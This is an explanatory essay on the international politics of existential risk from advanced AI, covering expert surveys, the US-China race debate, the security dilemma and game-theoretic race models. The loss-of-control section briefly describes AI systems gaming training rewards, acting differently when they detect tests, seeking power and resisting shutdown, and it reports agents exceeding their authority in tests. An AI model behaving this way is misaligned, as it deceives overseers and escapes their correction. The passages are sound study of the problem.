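# Grand strategy and international politics of existential risk from advanced AI

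## Why advanced AI is a problem of international politics

States compete and cooperate over advanced AI, meaning systems that could match or exceed human abilities. Such systems could pose an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. National law alone cannot deal with this risk, because governments have no authority over companies in other countries, and one project's mistake could harm people everywhere. The two states best placed to prevent a catastrophe, the United States and China, are rivals, and each has reasons to fear what the other might do with a lead in AI.

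### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in practically every field. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that ASI might be as far above people as people are above field mice. President Trump, however, now insists on calling AI "superintelligence", as the historian Harold James notes in *USA und China*, and he told the United Nations General Assembly that whoever wins at "SI" wins. US official texts of 2026 use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the phrase doesn't show that a document is about ASI.

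An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems improving AI. Better systems do more of the research, which produces still better systems, and this loop can extend to designing and manufacturing chips. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI engineers. Sceptics they cite reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and adoption, which take time.

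Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer correct or stop them. The systems need not be malicious or conscious for this to happen. A system with some other goal could harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need.

### What experts expect

The most cited evidence is a survey from the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Respondents gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16%, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. A different group, asked only about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%. These higher estimates are odd because the narrower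 event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it. Forecasts of timing were also sensitive to wording. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that they would be able to take over every occupation until 2116.

The survey's numbers are uncertain, because only 15% of the researchers contacted took part and knowing how to build AI is a different skill from forecasting. Still, the survey shows that more than a fringe is worried. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, as did 68% of all respondents. The median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion about as likely to be right as wrong.

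AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment had risen to 10%, and that the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task had moved earlier, to 2042. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. The spread of estimates matters more here than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of respondents put the danger at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

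In a more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, if business continues as usual, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the study's examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, and a financial loss of that size is far from extinction. The forecast therefore supports the claim that serious harm may be near, but it is little evidence about the risk of extinction.

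In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and other developers disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authority during tests (Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg explainer, 2026). In September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Opinion on the pace of AI development may also have shifted. In 2023, about 35% of the respondents to Grace and colleagues preferred slower AI progress and 38% preferred faster. In a new survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys differ in their questions and samples, so this is weak evidence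 of a trend.

Experts disagree about the size of the danger. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group refused to guess because they lacked the knowledge, as Omni reports in *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. This disagreement matters for strategy because a government that puts the risk at 1% might knowingly accept it to avoid domination by an enemy, while accepting a 25% risk for the same reason is very hard to defend.

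### Anarchy and grand strategy

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce agreements. States still trade and keep most treaties under anarchy. But while a court can fine or shut down a company that breaks a safety law, a government that breaks a promise about AI faces only the penalties other governments are willing and able to impose. States therefore practise self-help, which means that each ultimately relies on its own strength and allies. This can leave everyone worse off, because the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. This pattern is known as the security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues argue that regulation can sometimes stop AI competitors within one country from cutting corners, but that stopping them is much harder when no sovereign has authority over all of them.

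A grand strategy is a state's answer to this predicament. The political scientist Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), defined it as "a state's theory about how it can best 'cause' security for itself". To form such a theory, a state has to identify the threats it faces, choose remedies and explain why they should work. Containment, the American grand strategy of the Cold War, for example, rested on the claim that the Soviet system would mellow or break up if the United States kept it from expanding. That claim was the rationale for economic aid to Western Europe, the NATO alliance and a large nuclear arsenal.

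AI policy differs from grand strategy in being mostly domestic. It covers areas such as copyright, liability, hiring and research grants, and most of it would exist even if the world had a single government. Military doctrine is narrower than grand strategy. Posen defines it as the part of grand strategy that settles which military means a state will use and how. It would include, for example, a rule on whether a human must approve a drone's strike. The belief that the United States will be safe from ASI if it denies advanced chips to China is part of grand strategy. Like containment, it rests on a causal claim that may be true or false.

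Posen's definition also describes each state as producing security *for itself*, which fits some of the dangers of advanced AI but does not fit one of them.

### Three routes from rivalry to catastrophe

Rendall and colleagues name three ways in which a race to AGI could end badly.

**Being overtaken by a rival.** At most one state can win the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), and it may not be the United States. The losers fear that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. This can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because a dictatorship made permanent by ASI would close off humanity's better futures. Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable, and add that an American monopoly could empower dictators in the United States.

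A race to build advanced AI could lead to war. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. AI capability is harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so two governments could each go to war expecting to win. A state that saw its rival about to pull far ahead might also attack while it still could. Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt this: policymakers may dismiss artificial superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons, so attacking either would be dangerous.

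**Loss of control.** Developers train AI systems with rewards that stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect those rewards. This training reinforces a system's behavior, but the reasons for that behavior remain largely unknown. Testing is of limited help because frontier systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. Power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to seek them and resist being shut down. Rivalry makes these problems harder to solve because it shortens the time for safety research, draws money and staff away from it, encourages secrecy and hinders joint work between American and Chinese researchers.

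Loss of control is a distinct danger because it also harms the state that gets ahead. A state that fears being overtaken can, at least in principle, protect itself by taking the lead. But if the system it builds first escapes its control, getting ahead destroys it, along with its rival and every country that took no part. Nuclear war can also ruin both sides, but somebody has to decide to fight, and a government can deter that decision by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence doesn't work against loss of control because a laboratory can lose control of its own system without any enemy acting.

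In theory this gives rivals a common interest, since no state gains when another loses control of ASI, but the fear of defeat may prove stronger. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought lagging behind a rival was unacceptable. The least cautious competitor could impose that risk on everyone.

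All of this depends on how likely a hastily built ASI is to have the wrong goals, which nobody knows. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk from power-seeking AI is large or that there is none. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. That seems right, but it leaves the probability unknown. If alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) turns out to be easy, an AI race looks much more like past arms races.

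### The actors

The governments of the United States and China matter most, but neither fully controls the technology. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, describes two races, one between the superpowers and one among about five American companies, led by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The US government does not own these companies or decide what they build, but it influences them through export controls, procurement, permits and public signals. China's government has more direct tools, but *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others as commercial competitors with quite different business models. An agreement between the two governments would therefore have to bind companies as well as government agencies. In May 2026 they agreed to open an official dialogue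 on AI, according to Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* (2026).

The remaining actors do not lead in AI models, but each could slow those that do because it helps supply compute, the specialised chips used to train and run AI. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, makes nearly 90% of the world's high-end chips, according to an older estimate from the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits. South Korea supplies memory chips, and Japan supplies materials and equipment.

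### Three uncertainties

Much of the argument over strategy is about facts that nobody yet knows. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman made this point in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. They ask how far AI will go, how easily a rival can copy a breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier or plans to imitate and sell cheaply later. They allow two answers to each question, which gives eight possible worlds. In the table, "bounded" means AI that is impressive but uneven, and that reaches limits at least for a while.

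| AI progress | Catching up | China | What Sullivan and Feldman expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top, with room to slow down for safety |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread, so resilience counts for more than containment |
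| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead and a choice about how to use it |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | A grinding innovation race at lower stakes |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Bounded | Easy | Racing | A contest to spread each side's systems abroad |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G |

The same policy can be sensible in one row and useless in another. Strict chip controls suit the first row, where a short delay could be decisive, but they achieve almost nothing if China can catch up easily because it has built its own chips. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to pick the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst worlds, even if those seem unlikely.

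Evidence on the three questions is uneven. The surveys above show that experts disagree about how far AI will go. On whether China can catch up, Zee News cites the Stanford AI Index for a gap of only 2.7% in measured performance between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026, and the Cipher Brief piece puts China's lag at two to three months. These figures compare finished models, so they do not show whether China could keep pace through an intelligence explosion, when the quantity of chips might matter much more. On China's intentions, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies promoted the idea of a race to serve their own interests, though that would not by itself prove the idea false.

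The answers also influence one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence, so a world in which China holds back may not last. A larger gap is that none of the three questions covers whether superintelligence would be controllable. The essay treats loss of control as a problem to manage in several of the worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding a choice between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence only once it is clearly within reach. Rendall and colleagues' argument implies that this is late, because whether winning is worth anything depends on which kind it is.

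### The options

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) sort possible responses to advanced AI into four scenarios and rate each for the risk of loss of control, misuse by malicious or careless actors, war, and the lock-in of a bad regime. In a coordinated halt, states build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, then use them until researchers can justify continuing. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in here as middling and the other three as low, but concede that a halt is hard to achieve and is not a complete strategy. In a US national project, the US government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide, which limits misuse but carries a high risk of loss of control, war and lock-in. Light-touch rules leave development to private companies, much as today. This brings the benefits quickly but carries a high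 risk of misuse and loss of control, and Barnett and Scher doubt that governments would stay out for long once AI became vital to military power. In the sabotage scenario, states threaten to disrupt any AI project that goes too far, which slows development without much cooperation but leaves a high risk of war. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards loss of control as the default outcome of building artificial superintelligence soon. A reader who thinks alignment is easier would rate the national project and light-touch rules as less risky.

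## The security dilemma, and whether the United States and China are in a race

How well any of these strategies would work depends partly on why the United States and China compete over AI. Reassurance could calm both countries if each mainly fears the other, but if one wants to dominate, reassurance would give it a chance to gain an advantage. The two countries may also not be racing towards the same thing, and believing that they are could lead them to start.

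### How fear alone can produce an arms race

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the classic account of how states that want only safety can become enemies, because the steps one state takes to protect itself can make others less safe. The navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open, unlike bars on a house's windows, could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, as Germany knew well before the First World War.

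The pressure to arm depends heavily on what a state would lose if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive falling behind can wait for clear evidence of a threat, while a more vulnerable one has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The argument over superintelligence is similar. Someone who thinks the United States could survive six months in second place can wait to find out what China is doing before deciding whether to race.

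The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't notice it. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's arming as proof of aggression. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By the 1970s, Jervis writes, most American decision-makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack.

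Jervis argues that two variables largely determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an opponent's forces and take its territory than to protect one's own. The other is whether observers can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Together they give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
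| --- | --- | --- |
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous, because even peaceful states have to behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | A milder security dilemma, in which peaceful states can probably all be fairly safe. Most periods of history came closest to this. |
| **Preparations look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | Doubly stable. Europe could have been like this in the 1900s if its leaders had understood the weapons they had. |

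### Does AI favour attack or defence?

The offence-defence balance affects both arms races and crises. If a dollar spent on defence cancels more than a dollar spent on attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. If striking first gives an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. Beliefs about the balance matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that favoured the attacker, and they planned their alliances, budgets and mobilisations accordingly. They learned only after the war had begun that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender.

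AI doesn't have a single offence-defence balance, because hacking, drone warfare and biological weapons each have their own. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens to such a balance when both sides invest more. This question is useful for AI because AI can in effect multiply each side's effort, for instance by finding more flaws in software.

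Their simplest model concerns flaws that a system's developers don't know about. Suppose the system has *N* of them. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* flaws and the defender enough to find *D*, and each side's finds are random and independent of the other's. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. The expected number of useful flaws is therefore

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

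If a system has ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them, the attacker can expect to find 0.9 flaws that the defender missed when each side finds one. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 0.9 when each finds nine and to zero when each finds all ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who misses fewer of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern in a model of invasions, where small armies leave gaps in the line and large ones fill them.

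The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, although developers change software all the time, and AI now writes much of it. It also leaves out the possibility that both sides' AI tools tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result also depends on defenders making the effort. A hospital or water company that spends nothing on defence would not benefit. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern applies to missile defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

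AI might make computer systems more vulnerable for a period before eventually making them much safer. No one knows how long that period would last.

A larger offensive advantage does not always leave states worse off. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In the model, the states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack then takes a great deal of weaponry. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. This is little comfort if the winner of an AI race could dominate everyone else permanently, since most of the harm would then come after the fighting.

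### Why general-purpose AI looks both offensive and defensive

If observers can tell offensive from defensive preparations, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Jervis adds that peaceful states can then recognise one another and agree to ban the weapons most useful for attacking. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first acquire offensive weapons, which takes time and is hard to hide. Fortifications are the clearest example of a defensive preparation, since they can keep an army out but cannot occupy territory. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that such distinctions were possible, saying that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks this goes too far for many weapons.

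Madariaga's view is close to right for general-purpose AI models. A model that can find software flaws for a program's owner to fix can also find them for an intruder to exploit. The same data centre can train a model for tutoring, drug discovery or planning a military campaign, and it would look the same from outside. Jervis's warning time also largely disappears, because a government could turn a commercial model to hacking with some further training or just different instructions. A state with only forts would need years to build an invasion force.

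The commercial value of AI makes the purpose of developing it even harder to judge. Jervis notes that new railways alarmed neighbouring states more if they had no commercial use, because their purpose had to be military. Data centres have many commercial uses, so building them is less alarming than digging missile silos. But those uses also mean that building data centres openly for business proves very little about a government's intentions.

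Some work related to AI is plainly defensive, such as repairing old software, detecting new diseases early and learning how to keep AI systems under control. A state can do as much of this as it likes without threatening anyone. But it may think it also needs the most capable models to defend itself, and its rivals cannot know that it will use them only for defense. AI therefore belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures cannot be told apart. Whether offense or defense has the advantage probably varies from one use of AI to another.

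### Fear or ambition?

The security dilemma explains conflict between states that would be content with what they have, but some states want more. Jervis himself warns against seeing the dilemma everywhere. British leaders in the 1930s were inclined to believe that Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate, partly because of what they thought had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was merely insecure, but Germany was aggressive and the policy helped it. A similar argument about AI is that China wants primacy for its own sake, so an American slowdown would only help it catch up. Officials in Beijing could make the same argument about the United States.

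The two explanations predict different behaviour. If its rival gives up a real advantage, a frightened state should ease off, while an ambitious one should accept the concession and carry on. A frightened state's efforts should also rise and fall with its rival's, and it should accept limits on both sides if it can check that its rival is complying. Another test is whether a state is arming beyond what its defence requires. Neville Chamberlain applied it in January 1939, when Mussolini told him that Germany was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what the additional arms were for. This test works badly for AI, because nobody knows how much AI a country needs to be safe.

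*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) explains that defensive realists think it may be possible to infer a state's intentions from its military posture, while offensive realists think this is hopeless because aggressors have reasons to disguise their intentions.

Frightened and ambitious states behave alike when attack has a large advantage over defence. Jervis thinks it is somewhat misleading to ask whether Germany went to war in 1914 to expand or to protect its position, because war looked like the best way to do both. Similarly, if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, a China that only wanted to be left alone would have almost as much reason to race as one that wanted to rule, so its behaviour would reveal very little about its aims.

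### Is there a race?

Many American officials believe the United States is in a race with China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In September 2026, while some in the industry were calling for a slowdown, Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

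American officials' conduct is less consistent. Under President Biden, according to Transformer, senior officials worried that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, and they tried to keep advanced chips from China. Several of President Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the government has not consistently been racing. Selling the chips makes little sense in a race to superintelligence but could be sensible in a race for market share, so American officials who say "race" may be talking about different contests.

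The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is thinner, and the best of it comes from companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap in which AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict great demand for it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports critics' complaint that believers in the race exaggerated China's capabilities. That complaint is weaker now, because Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes a huge new Chinese model that can compete with the latest American ones. However, Kimi K3's developer promised to let anyone download and run it, which a country hoping to keep superintelligence to itself would be unlikely to allow.

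Chinese government documents point mostly to goals other than building AGI. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of the country's AI strategy, is about using AI across industry, and Transformer finds no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 includes only a cautious phrase about exploring paths to "general artificial intelligence". In the party newspaper *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI also suggests a technology with many uses more than a godlike machine.

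China's spending and organisation are consistent with these documents. Zhipu AI had raised about 2 billion dollars in total, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put 13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer regards as necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models are the way to AGI, and think an AGI would need a body with which to act in the world.

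The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The most dangerous fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Another of his essays is titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Much of the case against a race comes from this one group of researchers. The Transformer article draws on *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper. These sources therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

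### What companies gain from the story

American technology companies have cited competition with China to argue for public funding, against regulation, and for more military spending on AI. Transformer traces the practice back to at least 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large military contracts.

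The companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls on chips so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. Both arguments may be sincere, but the disagreement suggests that companies often cite China to justify what they already wanted. Government officials should be especially careful with such arguments, because they depend on these companies for much of what they know about AI.

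### The missile gap, and how a false belief can come true

The United States has misjudged a rival's programme before. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, US intelligence agencies projected that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these projections by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union was behind, and in September 1961 US intelligence put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

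By then Kennedy had already sped up American missile production, and his administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union, now badly behind, built quickly through the 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller force if it had known Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. The mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was ahead had therefore helped to bring about an actual Soviet lead. It did not create the rivalry, since the two countries were already enemies and building missiles.

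Something similar could happen with AI. American officials who believe China is racing might remove safety rules, pour money into the largest models and try to keep chips from China. Chinese officials would see a rival that openly seeks dominance, and might start a crash programme they had not planned. The Americans would take this as proof that they had been right. One person's remark suggests that the first part of this may already be happening. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 complained that the opening line of the AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

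The mistake could also be harder to correct this time. Analysts could count missile launchers in satellite images, and they can find large data centres the same way, but the images cannot show what the models inside can do.

### Would Beijing say so?

A Chinese government that was planning to race would have good reasons to keep quiet, because an announcement would probably bring tighter American controls on chips and might push the United States to speed up. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to frighten Americans. Chinese leaders who wanted Americans to relax could instead understate their ambitions, and public plans about AI in factories and hospitals would be a good way to do that.

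Other parts of the public record are less reassuring than the AI+ Initiative. In 2017 China's government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and in April 2023 the party's Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI and its risks. China's restraint may also reflect limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, they might change course as soon as they had the chips.

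China's actions are better evidence of whether it is racing than its publications are. A government can keep a plan secret, but a crash programme on the American model would need huge numbers of chips, new power supplies and many of the country's best engineers, which would be hard to hide for long. The lack of visible preparations is therefore evidence that China was not running a state-led race to superintelligence by the middle of 2026. It is weaker evidence against a smaller secret project, or one that relied more on better algorithms than on chips.

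Even if the American government were sure that China was not racing and did not intend to, it would still have to ask what China would do once superintelligence looked close. Jervis observes that leaders who are committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to the same course.

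## What game theory says about racing and safety

If superintelligence looked close, China's decisions would depend partly on what its leaders expected the United States to do, and American decisions would depend in turn on expectations about China. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, where each player's best move depends on what the others do. Researchers have used it to model AI races since at least 2013. They disagree about whether self-interested states would skip safety precautions, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race.

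### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

A common argument for racing is that a rival will build advanced AI if we don't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

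*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) assigns numbers to the outcomes in the AI version, though only their order matters. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3.

The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other to help will settle for a hare. Swapping the two highest payoffs in the AI example turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

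| A state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |
| Stag hunt: hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt: race | 3 | 2 |

An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual racing. The stag hunt has two, mutual racing and mutual restraint.

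The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. Cooperation requires changing the payoffs, for instance with penalties, which is hard when no authority stands above states. In a stag hunt, a state that expects restraint wants to show restraint too, so an agreement can last as long as both sides believe in it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust problem of this second kind. Some company leaders talk as if they agree. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. These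 are stag-hunt preferences, though executives risk little by expressing them.

A race can become more dangerous and still be a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing weakens safety research and could undermine nuclear deterrence, so they lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone (4) is still better than mutual restraint (3), and mutual racing (1) is still better than restraint against a racer (0). The payoff for racing alone determines whether the game changes. If a lone racer might well lose control of what it builds, that payoff could fall below 3, and the best reply to restraint would then be restraint.

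### How competition erodes safety

States choose how many precautions to take as well as whether to race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

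A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that trims its precautions slightly has a better chance of winning, but if it does win, a disaster is more likely. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two effects balance at

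*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

where *n* is the number of teams and *s* cannot exceed 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity grows or more teams join. It rises with *μ*, because when teams differ widely in skill, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When *μ* is 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

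| | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is known, the leader cuts corners on safety whenever the runner-up is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak. But with two teams and both *μ* and enmity halved, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are known. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and *μ* is high, because the winner is then less likely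 to be weak.

Enmity in this model is the gap in value between winning and losing, as a share of the gap between winning and disaster. Two governments that detest each other could still have low enmity by this measure if both thought extinction far worse than defeat.

### When it helps to know a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a lottery between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of beating a rival is

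*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

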